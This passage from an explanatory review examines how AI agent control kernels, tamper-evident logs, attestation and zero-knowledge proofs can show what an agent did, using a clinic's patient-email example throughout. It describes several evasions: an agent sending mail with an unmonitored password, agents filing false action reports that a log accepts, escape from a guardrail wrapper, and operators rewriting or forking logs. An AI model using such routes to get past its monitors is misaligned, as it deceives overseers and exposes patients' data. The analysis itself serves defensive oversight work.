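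FORGE and Tether resolve conflicts by giving denials priority. Sistla and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing denial. This is good for secrecy, but the clinic's emergency rule would then have no effect, so the clinic would have to write the emergency into the consent rule as an exception. Palumbo and colleagues say that developers can check a Datalog policy in advance for contradictions and redundant rules, although these checks are not always complete when rules refer to themselves.

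Gaps are harder to find, because a missing rule leaves no text to inspect. When Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate a written policy, they check that every requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the original text. The second check matters because language models make subtle mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the model dropped the word "bulk" when translating a restriction on bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a harmless change to one appointment. Neither check can reveal a requirement that the policy's writers forgot.

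Li and colleagues found such omissions in published "skills", packages of instructions and tools for agents. They examined 216 runs, confirmed violations in 34, and traced some of the violations to the instructions. NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. An example in Cloudflare's package broke the package's own rule about handling secrets.

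A policy can also contain a permission or instruction that nothing can ever trigger. The care robot's rules seem to include one. If a patient cares about privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to leave the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it should do nothing. Taken literally, this means the enforcer never tells the robot to ask, because the robot has not asked yet.

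The wording may just be a mistake in the published table. But the 750 tests would not have exposed such a fault, because they set each condition at random. Some would have started with permission already requested, a situation the rule itself could never produce.

### Proving that a policy keeps an invariant

An invariant is a statement that remains true throughout a run. Tests can show that a policy preserves an invariant in the runs that somebody tried, but a proof can cover runs of any length. Sistla and colleagues write Tether's policies in Lean, so the policy that the monitor enforces is also the one that the proof is about. The policy's author specifies a starting state and a bad state, and then seeks a proof of this statement:

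*For every finite sequence of actions, carrying it out under the policy from the starting state does not lead to the bad state.*

A language model tries to write the proof, and Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the model. If the policy is faulty, the model looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the bad state.

One of their invariants is that secret data never enters the agent's context, or working memory. Tether has four secrecy levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The context's label is the highest level of anything the agent has read. The core of the argument is short:

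1. At the start, the context's label is Sensitive or lower, by assumption.
2. Of Tether's eleven types of action, only reading a resource and receiving data from the network can raise the label.
3. The policy denies both when the source is Secret, so neither can raise the label above Sensitive.
4. If the invariant holds after *n* actions, it therefore also holds after *n* + 1, and so it holds after any number.

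This would be of little use if data could lose its label when copied, so Sistla and colleagues also prove that no series of copies can bring data initially labelled Secret into the context.

A policy of 24 rules has been proved to satisfy seven invariants, including that secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator privileges after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. All seven are prohibitions, so showing that an agent can still do its job under the policy requires separate evidence.

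Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents. It blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. These figures cover only runs in which Tether could model every action. The researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

The proofs also assume that Tether correctly infers what each command does. When Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether did not account for hard links, which give one file more than one name. After two rounds of repairs, none of the attempts succeeded, although the test had only ten tasks. Proofs about the policy could not have revealed these faults, because they take the inferred actions as given.

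A flawless proof doesn't show that the invariant was the right one. Suppose the clinic labels every patient record Secret and proves that no Secret data reaches an outside address. That invariant also blocks every referral that a patient has agreed to. To permit those referrals, the clinic would need an action that lowers a record's label once consent is on file. Sistla and colleagues left out such "declassify" actions because their own policy didn't need them, but say these actions would be easy to add.

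With that change, the clinic could prove that records leave only after declassification. The proof would still hold if the agent sent the physiotherapist notes about depression from ten years ago, or uploaded a file labelled Public into which a receptionist had typed a patient's diagnosis. Lean can check that the policy follows from the labels and rules, but people have to judge whether the policy matches what they meant by privacy.

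### Whether code can capture contested moral terms

One view is that code can uphold contested values by setting hard limits on a few actions. A clinic can forbid its agent to email a record to a stranger without defining privacy. People can accept that limit for different reasons, and they can all check whether the agent kept to it. Arkin's ban on attacks close to cultural landmarks also protects something of value without defining culture.

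The interviews about the care robot offer some support for this view. The experts didn't dispute that the robot should withhold medical data when a patient hasn't consented, but they disagreed about which principle to list beside the rule. One regarded consent as a legal requirement, while two saw it as a matter of the patient's autonomy.

The opposing view is that moral terms apply differently in circumstances that nobody can list beforehand, so someone has to judge each case as it arises. The experts' disagreement about why consent is required also supports this view once an exception comes up. If a patient is unconscious, an expert who thinks consent protects autonomy would ask what the patient would have wanted, while one who thinks it is a legal requirement would ask what the law permits in an emergency. These questions may have different answers, so experts who agreed on the rule might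 disagree about the exception. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the legal interpretation, which only one of the four experts had proposed.

Some harmful actions, such as sabotaging a file that the agent has permission to edit, can't be recognised without interpreting their content. By Sistla and colleagues' count, this applies to 28.2% of runs on one of their benchmarks and 22.1% on the other. They suggest pairing Tether with trusted classifiers for these cases, but that would bring back the error rates of learned judges.

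Hard limits are most justified where a wrong release is permanent and a wrong refusal is easy to correct. A patient whose own record doesn't arrive can phone the clinic, and a receptionist can verify her identity and send it. The unconscious patient can't phone, and a refusal could harm her as permanently as a disclosure. No default is safe for her, so the clinic would need a doctor who can decide while the gate holds the email.

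## What signed and hash-linked records prove

When a doctor decides an urgent case while the gate holds the email, the patient's family may later ask who allowed what, and may want more evidence than the clinic's word. Premise 4 is that the evidence shows the real check on the real action and omits nothing. Kernels usually supply this evidence as signed records linked by hashes. These records can reveal that somebody changed the log after the kernel wrote it, but they are much weaker evidence of which emails were sent.

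### A record of one decision

Suppose a fault in the consent register leads the kernel to allow the physiotherapy referral, although the patient never agreed to it. The kernel writes record 42 in its log, shown here with invented, shortened digests:

| Field | Content | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 42 | The record's place in the log |
| Action digest | 7c1e… | Whether a particular email is the one the kernel judged |
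| Policy digest | b904… | Which version of the rules the record names |
| Decision | Allow | What the kernel answered |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:14:07 | When this happened, by the kernel's clock |
| Previous record's hash | 55ad… | Whether record 41 is still the same |
| Signature | e3f0… | Whether the holder of the kernel's key signed the fields above |

The action digest has to cover the recipient, the text and the attachment. If it covered only the text, the clinic could swap the attachment and the email would still match its record. A digest of a short, predictable message can also reveal the message, because anyone can hash a list of likely messages and look for a match. The clinic can prevent this by adding a long random number to the message before hashing it and keeping the number secret.

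Record 43 will contain the hash of record 42, record 44 will contain the hash of record 43, and so on. This is a hash chain. Now suppose an administrator wants to hide the mistake. What an auditor notices depends on how the administrator goes about it:

- If the administrator changes "Allow" to "Refuse" without having the key, the signature on record 42 fails. The hash stored in record 43 doesn't match either.
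- If the administrator deletes record 42, every remaining signature is valid, but record 43 doesn't contain the hash of record 41.
- If the administrator deletes record 42 and everything after it, no check fails. The log simply appears to end on Tuesday morning, and the auditor has to know from some other source that it should be longer.
- If the administrator has the key, they can change record 42, sign it again, put its new hash into record 43, sign that, and continue to the end of the log. Every check then passes.

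### Merkle trees

A hash chain is also slow to check, because to confirm that one record belongs to a long log, an auditor has to work through the records between it and a hash they trust. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, avoids this by using a Merkle tree in PunkGo, a kernel that logs what AI agents do on a person's own computer.

A Merkle tree hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the tree head. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F:

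*C = hash(A, B)*

*G = hash(D, F)*

*H = hash(C, G)*

H is the tree head. A change to any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including H.

Suppose a patient wants to confirm that record 3 is in the log. She hashes the record to get D, and the clinic sends her F and C. She calculates G from D and F, then H from C and G, and compares H with the clinic's signed tree head. F and C are an inclusion proof. She doesn't need to see any other patient's record, and doubling the size of the log adds only about one hash to the proof. In PunkGo, a proof for a log of 10,000 entries has 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Producing one took about 19 milliseconds at that size, because the software first loads every hash in the log, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries.

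A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. If an auditor saved the tree head H on Monday and the clinic has added two records by Friday, the clinic sends J, the hash of the new pair. The auditor calculates hash(H, J) and compares it with Friday's tree head. If the clinic had changed record 3 after Monday, the left half of Friday's tree would no longer hash to H, and the clinic could not feasibly find a J that made the two hashes match.

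Both proofs are standard in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the log issues a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen it can later demand an inclusion proof. Failure to produce the proof is evidence of misconduct by the log. The clinic could likewise give the patient a signed receipt for each decision about her record. It would then risk detection if it dropped a decision, because she could ask for proof that the decision was logged.

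### When the operator holds the key

The clinic can still alter record 42, rebuild the Merkle tree and sign a new tree head. An auditor who never saw the old head has nothing to compare the new one with. In Zhang's tamper test, the tester logged five actions, then changed the third directly in the database. The inclusion proof failed against the original tree head, so the test depended on having kept that head. Zhang's threat model excludes anyone with full control of the machine, since they could rebuild the tree.

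*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes an untrusted logger. Auditors repeatedly challenge it to prove that old events are still present and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before. This protects only events recorded before the logger became untrustworthy, and Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody knows when that happened. If the clinic's original record is false, the proofs will show only that it hasn't been altered.

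The clinic might also keep two logs, showing the regulator one in which record 42 is marked "Refuse" and its insurer one in which the same record is marked "Allow". Each log would pass every consistency proof because records are only ever appended to it. The regulator and the insurer would discover the deception only if they compared tree heads, which they have no particular reason to do.

Co-signers address both problems. A co-signer, such as a patients' association, keeps the last tree head it accepted and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a co-signature as a statement that the co-signer made this check. The first co-signature is weaker evidence, because there is no earlier head to check against. A single co-signer also can't tell whether the clinic is showing somebody else a different log.

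An auditor can therefore require several co-signatures. Suppose the clinic has three co-signers and the auditor requires two. To get two different logs signed, the clinic would need at least one co-signer to sign both, and an honest one would refuse. In general, any two groups of *q* co-signers drawn from *n* share at least 2*q* − *n* members. With four co-signers and two required, the clinic could show each log to a different pair with no member in common.

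Co-signing protects records only after the co-signers sign. If they sign once a day, the clinic can rewrite that day's records before the next signing, unless somebody already holds a receipt for one of those records.

Companies have started to sell logs of this kind. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* describes a product that Traefik planned to release by the end of September 2026. It logs both the actions its gateway allows and those it refuses, and co-signers check that the operator only adds to the log. The co-signers receive tree heads and proofs but not the log's contents, so a clinic could use an outside co-signer without disclosing patients' data. Traefik says this lets an auditor challenge a rewritten history even if the operator holds the signing key. The description is Traefik's own and includes no test results. Traefik also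 suggests that a company could put the co-signer under its own risk team. That would help against a dishonest administrator but give outsiders little protection against the company itself.

Dobrin and Chmiel's log requires signatures from both the kernel and the operator. Their 18 tests included deleting the log's most recent entries and forging a tree head with only one stolen key, and the software detected both. But an operator who controls the machine could presumably produce both signatures, so outsiders would still need an independent co-signer.

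### Four claims about the same email

People who say that a log "proves" what happened may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | What supports it | How it can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | Hashes, signatures and co-signers | Somebody changed the record before the co-signers signed |
| The kernel made this decision | A signature with the kernel's key | A thief used the key, or the kernel signed without making the check |
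| The effect matched the decision | A comparison between the approved email and the one the mail server sent | Software swapped the attachment after the check |
| No effect is missing | Control of every route by which an email can leave | The agent had another password |

Cryptography comes close to establishing the first claim if the co-signers are honest and sign soon enough. It does less to establish the second, because a signature shows only that someone with the key signed the decision. Attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are attempts to show that the right program made the check.

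Proving the third claim requires a trustworthy component where the effect happens. The mail server could hash each message as it sends it and log the digest, so that an auditor could compare it with the action digest in the kernel's record. Without such a component, even an elaborate test may show only what the kernel decided. Dobrin and Chmiel, for example, tested their kernel with a self-modifying system but did not confirm that the changes the kernel authorised persisted.

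Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo's kernel records "what agents claim to have done, not necessarily what actually happened". An agent runs programs outside the kernel, then reports the digests of the input and output and whether the program succeeded. The kernel checks the report's format, but not whether the digests refer to any real content. An agent could upload a patient's file, report that it had tidied the appointment list, and receive a valid inclusion proof for the false report.

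Zhang defends the design by comparing it with Certificate Transparency, where a log records an authority's claim to have issued a certificate without checking that the certificate's content is correct. Knowing who claimed what, and when, has some value. But the comparison is less reassuring for AI agents, because the agent making the claim is the party that PunkGo is supposed to guard against. Zhang thinks people are entitled to a "complete, verifiable record", but the design would at best give them a complete record of what agents reported to the kernel.

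The fourth claim is different again, since no signature or hash can reveal a record that nobody wrote.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to bring the four claims together in one object that a program can check. Both work for a company called AlphaBitCore. Their design has a Gateway that allows or denies actions, an Effector that carries them out, and a Recorder that signs and stores the log. An execution consists of three parts:

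- The contract, *C*, identifies whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and how long the permission lasts.
- The event stream, *T*, is a set of signed records of the agent's steps, each linked to the steps that led to it.
- The replay context, *R*, contains what somebody would need to run the steps again, such as the versions of the model and tools, any random seeds, and copies of data from outside.

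For the referral, *R* would include the consent register's reply. If someone later changed that reply from "no consent" to "consent", its digest would no longer match the event stream.

A program called the validator first checks that the three parts are well formed, and then checks five invariants:

1. The execution starts with a single signed permission, under a contract that was in force, and every effect traces back to it.
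2. Each effect has an earlier signed "allow" from the Gateway, which covers that kind of action.
3. No recorded effect follows from a "deny".
4. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, and the Recorder's signatures are valid.
5. The digest of each step's declared inputs matches the replay context.

If everything passes, the system can issue a signed certificate.

The validator checks only the files it receives. Rhodes and Kang therefore distinguish the invariants from the guarantees they want about the world, such as that a denied action had no lasting effect. If the agent's script sends the referral after a denial and nobody records that it did, the third invariant still holds but the corresponding guarantee fails.

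Their main theorem limits the chance that an attacker can produce an execution that passes the validator but breaks one of the guarantees. In slightly simplified notation:

*P(undetected violation) ≤ q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃²h + m + u + t*

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the chances that someone forges the Gateway's or the Recorder's signature, and *h* is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The *q*s count the opportunities for each. The last three terms are failure rates of the deployment: *m* for effects that nobody recorded, *u* for inputs that nobody declared, and *t* for faults in the Recorder's clock. The proof shows that every such violation requires at least one forgery, hash collision or deployment failure, so its probability can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

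Invented but plausible numbers show which terms matter. Suppose *s₁*, *s₂* and *h* are each 2⁻¹²⁸, and each *q* is about a billion, or 2³⁰. The two signature terms are 2⁻⁹⁸ each, and the hash term is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸. The cryptographic terms total about 3 × 10⁻²¹. If the chance of an unrecorded effect, *m*, is 1 in 1,000, it is about 300 quadrillion times larger. Stronger signatures would therefore make no noticeable difference to the total, but finding one forgotten mailbox password might.

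The theorem treats *m* as the chance of failure over the whole execution. If the clinic instead had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to record each email, and sent 200 independent emails a day, it would have an 18% chance each day of missing at least one. The risk is higher if an agent is looking for an unrecorded route, because once it finds the mailbox password, it can use it every time. A small average failure rate then no longer describes the risk.

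Rhodes and Kang don't measure *m*, *u* or *t*, which they say depend on operational controls such as credential management. An undeclared input might be a calendar that the agent consulted without saving a copy. Replaying the steps could then give a different result, and nobody could tell from the log alone what was missing. The clock term covers a clock that runs backwards, but not one that is steadily an hour slow, which could make an expired contract look valid.

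The theorem also assumes that the Gateway's and Recorder's keys are safe, so it does not account for a stolen key. The clinic would hold both keys, so the theorem does not protect patients against fraud by the clinic itself. A valid execution also does not show that the contract was a good one, as Rhodes and Kang acknowledge.

### Exclusive credentials and complete records

The most useful result for the clinic is a lemma about missing effects. Under four conditions, every lasting change within a declared boundary has a record that the Recorder sealed before the change took place:

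1. Making such a change requires the Effector's credentials.
2. Before making a change, the Effector must send a record to the Recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

In the proof, the first and third conditions require every change to go through the Effector. The second requires the Effector to have an acknowledgement before it acts, and the fourth prevents anyone else from forging that acknowledgement.

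This connects Premise 4 to Premise 1. The clinic might give its mail gateway the only working password so that the agent can't avoid the check. If the gateway also waits for a sealed record before it sends anything, restricting the password in this way also makes the log complete. The leftover mailbox password would let the agent bypass both the check and the log. The lemma covers only "persistent mutations", such as changes to a database, and Rhodes and Kang classify external effects separately. The same reasoning seems to work for email, as long as the boundary includes every way of sending it.

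The lemma doesn't let an auditor treat each record as proof that an email arrived. The Recorder seals the record before the mail server sends the email, so if the server crashes in between, the log contains an email that nobody received. For a patient worried about disclosure, this error is better than an email sent without a record. A second record of the mail server's response would help the auditor.

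Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on a single computer, averaging 1,000 trials for each workload. Their checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds to one simple action, increasing its time from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. They added the same amount to a batch of 50 parallel actions, which was only 4.4% of the batch's total time. A typical stream of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes. The replay context also includes copies of outside data, which could be 10 to 100 times larger than the event stream for an agent that reads long documents.

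Rhodes and Kang also tested the validator on faulty executions, including 10,000 trials in which an effect bypassed the Gateway and 10,000 in which the log had been altered. It rejected all of them and accepted every unmodified execution in the control set. They write that these numbers "confirm the mechanism, not a security property", since the faults break the invariants by construction. Even the Gateway bypasses left a record for the validator to reject, whereas the clinic's script would leave no record.

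### Proving a refusal

A patient may care most about the emails that the kernel stopped. Dobrin and Chmiel require a log entry for every *allowed* action, so an auditor reading such a log can't tell whether the agent never tried to send the patient's record or tried 500 times and was blocked. That many attempts would suggest that something was wrong with the agent.

PunkGo also leaves actions that exceed an agent's permissions out of its log. In one test, Zhang submitted 15 permitted actions and 5 forbidden ones, and the log contained only the permitted ones. Zhang says operators could choose to log rejections as an extension. Forbidden attempts also appear to use none of an agent's limited "energy" budget, because the software, as Zhang describes it, rejects them before the step that deducts energy. This conflicts with Zhang's argument that agents can't keep probing for weaknesses because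 every attempt uses up energy.

Simply logging refusals leaves the clinic free to decide which requests to mention. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes logging each request before the safety check begins. SCITT is an architecture for registering signed statements in transparency logs, and the proposal is an individual's draft rather than an adopted internet standard. It concerns systems that generate text or images, but the clinic could apply the same rule to emails. Each attempt must have exactly one outcome:

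*attempts = refusals + completed requests + errors*

If the clinic logged 200 attempts, 45 refusals, 150 completed requests and 4 errors, an auditor would know that one outcome was missing. The request might still be in progress, or the clinic might have hidden its outcome.

The clinic can still cheat by deleting both an attempt and its outcome, which keeps the totals equal. Kamimura says detecting this requires a commitment to the whole set of records, such as a transparency log. Even then, an attempt that the clinic never logged would go undetected. An earlier version of the draft said that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging. The current version says only that it makes some selective logging detectable.

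In *Refusal Transparency*, Sabey (2026) instead publishes the results of staged attacks. For the clinic, a test program could start a fresh copy of the system every night and try to email a fictional patient's record without consent. It would then publish the exact refusal message and the complete test log, signed by the clinic. Anyone could check that the log contains no "email sent" event. If the kernel failed to refuse, the report would have to record the failure but would still carry a valid signature, so readers need to check the result as well as the signature.

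Each report contains a seed, a random-looking value that determines details such as the identifiers in the test. An old log won't match a new seed, so the clinic can't publish the same successful test every night. But the clinic chooses the seeds, so it could run a year's worth of tests in one afternoon, put false dates on them, and publish one each night. Sabey recommends deriving each seed from the previous report, but the clinic could still generate the whole series in advance. The regulator could prevent this by choosing a new seed every day.

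Sabey acknowledges that the operator vouches for its own tests, and that a report doesn't identify which build the operator tested. The clinic could test a sound copy while running a faulty one. The reports also cover only the attacks in the test suite and the times when the tests ran. They are better evidence that a kernel can block a certain kind of action than that it blocked a particular email.

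For that email, the clinic would need a signed refusal, which would show only that the kernel refused one request. If the agent then used the mailbox password to send the same file, the refusal would still be genuine and every proof about it would still be valid. To show that the patient's record never left the clinic, the clinic would also have to produce the mail server's log and account for every other route the file could have taken out.

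## Proving the check was run: attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A log can be complete and unaltered even if the checks it records never ran. Suppose the clinic wants to avoid delayed referrals, so it replaces its kernel with a program that signs "allow" for every email without consulting the consent register. If the new program has the old key, every signature will verify. Premise 4 requires evidence that the real check ran, so an outsider also needs to know which program made the decision. Attestation uses hardware to identify that program. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result, whichever machine ran it.

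### How attestation identifies a program

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The isolation is meant to stop even an administrator from reading or changing the program inside. Intel's and AMD's current versions can hold a whole virtual machine. According to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the virtual machine can typically extend this protection to a suitable graphics processor, such as NVIDIA's H100.

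If the clinic ran its kernel in an enclave, a regulator could identify it as follows:

1. As the kernel starts, the hardware hashes its code and configuration. The resulting digest is the kernel's measurement.
2. The kernel generates a new signing key inside the enclave and never lets the private half out.
3. The regulator sends the kernel a random number, so that the clinic can't reply with an old report.
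4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the kernel's public key. It signs with an attestation key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The regulator checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the one for the approved kernel.

If the two measurements match, the regulator can attribute any decision signed with the kernel's key to the approved program. The permissive replacement would have a different measurement and could not use the approved kernel's key, which stays in the enclave.

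The regulator can calculate the expected measurement from published source code, provided that the code always compiles to exactly the same program. With a closed-source kernel such as Aegis, the regulator would have to accept the vendor's figure for the expected measurement. A match would then show that the vendor's program is running, but not what that program does.

Regulators can also leave the comparison to a separate verifier. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier compares the evidence with reference values and returns the result to whoever relies on it. This saves regulators work, but they must then trust the verifier too.

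### What attestation leaves to trust

The measurement describes the kernel as it was at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug to change the running program, the next report will still contain the approved measurement. The enclave doesn't protect data on disk either, so the kernel has to encrypt its files and check that nobody has altered them.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that attestation has traditionally focused on the state of the platform. It presents a system called AEGIS (not Mazzocchetti's system of the same name) that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job somebody authorised, which is closer to what a patient wants to know. The system works only if it observes every relevant action and somebody has described the job correctly.

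Outsiders also have to trust the manufacturer, which designs the isolation and certifies the keys. Published attacks have weakened this trust. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes StackWarp, a recently disclosed flaw that affects several generations of AMD processors and can break the integrity of a protected virtual machine. Operators need a firmware update to fix it. Other attacks have extracted secrets from enclaves indirectly, and anyone who obtained an attestation key could sign a report for a program that never ran.

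A newly discovered flaw casts doubt on old reports too, because nobody can tell whether an attacker already knew about the flaw when the hardware signed those reports. The clinic also has physical access to its own server, which makes some attacks easier. It could rent a server from a cloud provider instead, but outsiders would then have to trust the provider.

Some systems replace co-signers with attested hardware. In these systems, enclave code that the log's operator can't alter controls the log's latest state, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* explains. Patients would then depend on a chip manufacturer instead of a patients' association.

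### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply attestation to cases where a developer may be lying about a chatbot running a certain safety filter, or guardrail. Several of the researchers work for the company Sahara AI.

Their design puts the guardrail inside a public "wrapper" program that runs in an enclave. The hardware measures the wrapper, and the wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. Everything that enters or leaves the agent, including any tool calls, passes through the wrapper. For each response, the enclave produces a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the response. A user can check the document without seeing the developer's prompts.

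Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation document in 100 and the response in 100, and verification detected every change. Each attack altered something that a hash or signature covers, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed.

The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating the attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Hosting cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mostly because the enclave needs a larger machine to keep the entire guardrail system in memory. Over a 30-day month that is about $138 instead of $7.50, which a clinic could probably afford. Sharma puts the premium at 10–20% for machines of equal power, so the isolation itself seems to add little to the cost.

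Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and look for harmful responses that pass it.

The agent might also find a bug in the wrapper that lets it run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. An enclave protects its contents from the rest of the machine, but here the agent is inside it too. Dobrin and Chmiel see the same weakness in controls inside the agent's process. To reduce this risk, Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the developer's private part to prompts that can't execute.

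The experiment has another gap. Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper contacted over the internet, so the hardware measured the program that requested the verdict but not the model that produced it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found no attested inference (running a model inside an enclave) available through the ordinary programming interfaces of Google, Amazon, Anthropic or OpenAI. It suggests that companies could adapt existing technology to meet a regulator's requirement for attested inference within two to three years.

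### TRACE, a common format for attested records

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a shared evidence format, so that a regulator who inspects many clinics would not have to learn a new one for each supplier. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside enclaves.

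PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on a public repository of Python software, includes a sample record with these main fields:

| Field | Content | Related standard |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, version and a digest of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX |
| Runtime | Type of hardware and the measurement | RATS |
| Policy | Policy digest, version and whether the system enforces it | None listed |
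| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls and their number | MCP or A2A |
| Build provenance | How somebody built the software | SLSA |
| Appraisal | A verifier's judgement of the evidence | EAR |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in an append-only log | SCITT |

The record, which also contains a public key, is a signed token in a format called EAT. RATS defines the roles in attestation, such as the verifier. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the Internet Engineering Task Force published RATS in 2023 and EAT in 2025, but EAR was still a draft in May 2026.

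The version of TRACE released in June 2026 was a draft, numbered 0.1, and its developers warned of incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi as joint developers, although the Technology Innovation Institute (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. The foundation also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work in its announcement, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

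The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads within ten weeks. Downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations use TRACE, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

For the clinic, a TRACE record would link the kernel's measurement to a policy digest and a set of tool calls, but the sample has no field for an individual decision. To check whether the kernel refused the referral, an auditor would need the full transcript, and the clinic's software would have to record refusals there.

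Some fields also depend on more than the local hardware. The sample gives a digest for the weights of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the clinic used that model over the internet, its own enclave could not measure the weights, so someone else would have to supply the digest. The reliability of the "confidential" label also depends on the process that assigned it.

TRACE can help to show which tool calls an enclave recorded, but the clinic's script sent its email without using the governed tool. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, therefore goes too far in saying that wide use of TRACE would let people limit agents' actions and "prove what they actually did". Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, also points out that a record doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

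### A zero-knowledge proof of the consent check

The clinic could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the check gave the right answer, so that the regulator no longer needs to trust the hardware. The proof can show that a patient consented without revealing her consent form, which protects her privacy.

The clinic first publishes four things:

- *p*, the policy digest
- *a*, the digest of the email
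- *r*, the tree head of the consent register
- the result, "allow"

It keeps the email *e*, the random number *n* that it hashed with the email, and the consent record *c* as the secret input. It then proves this statement:

*The clinic knows e, n and c such that hash(e, n) = a, the record c is in the register with tree head r, and the rules with digest p return "allow" for e and c.*

The tree head stops the clinic from inventing a consent record for the occasion. If co-signers have already signed *r*, the clinic also can't add a record later and pretend that it was there on Tuesday. The clinic has to prove that it "knows" a harmless email with the digest *a*, rather than just that one exists. A hash function maps an unlimited number of possible files to a limited number of digests, so such an email may well exist even if the real one was a breach, but nobody can feasibly find a second email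 that matches.

A proof system needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the clinic has a suitable email and consent record and follows the procedure, the regulator's check succeeds.
- **Soundness:** if the clinic has no such secret input, it can't produce a proof that passes, except with a negligible probability.
- **Zero-knowledge:** the regulator learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the secret input, such as whose consent it was.

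Cryptographers define zero-knowledge through a simulator, a procedure that produces imitation proofs without the secret input. If nobody can distinguish the imitations from real proofs, a real proof can't reveal anything about the consent record. The simulator has an advantage that a dishonest clinic lacks, such as choosing the verifier's random questions in advance, so the clinic can't use it to forge proofs.

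Before the clinic can prove anything, an engineer has to translate the statement into equations. If the engineer forgets the equation that ties *c* to the register, the proof system will accept an invented consent record. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the invented record satisfies every equation the engineer wrote. The regulator therefore has to trust the equations or have somebody review them.

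### How a STARK works

Aegis uses a kind of proof called a STARK, or "scalable transparent argument of knowledge". In a simplified version, the clinic would write out every step of the computation in a large table, with equations linking each row to the next. It would then encode the table so that even one wrong step spoils a large share of the entries, and publish the head of a Merkle tree built over the encoded entries.

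A hash of that tree head determines which entries the clinic must reveal, so the clinic can't choose convenient ones. The regulator checks the equations at those entries. If each check has an even chance of finding an error, 80 independent checks will all miss it with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴.

"Scalable" means that the time to check a proof grows much more slowly than the computation. "Transparent" means that the system needs no secret setup. In some other systems, somebody has to generate secret numbers at the start and destroy them, and anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. STARKs also rely mainly on hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers better than most current signatures. However, STARK proofs are usually larger than those of systems with a secret setup.

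### Proving a rule and proving a neural judge

Checking the consent rule takes a few hashes and comparisons, so proving it should be fairly quick. There are few measurements for rules like this, apart from Mazzocchetti's unconfirmed figure of 9.4 milliseconds for Aegis.

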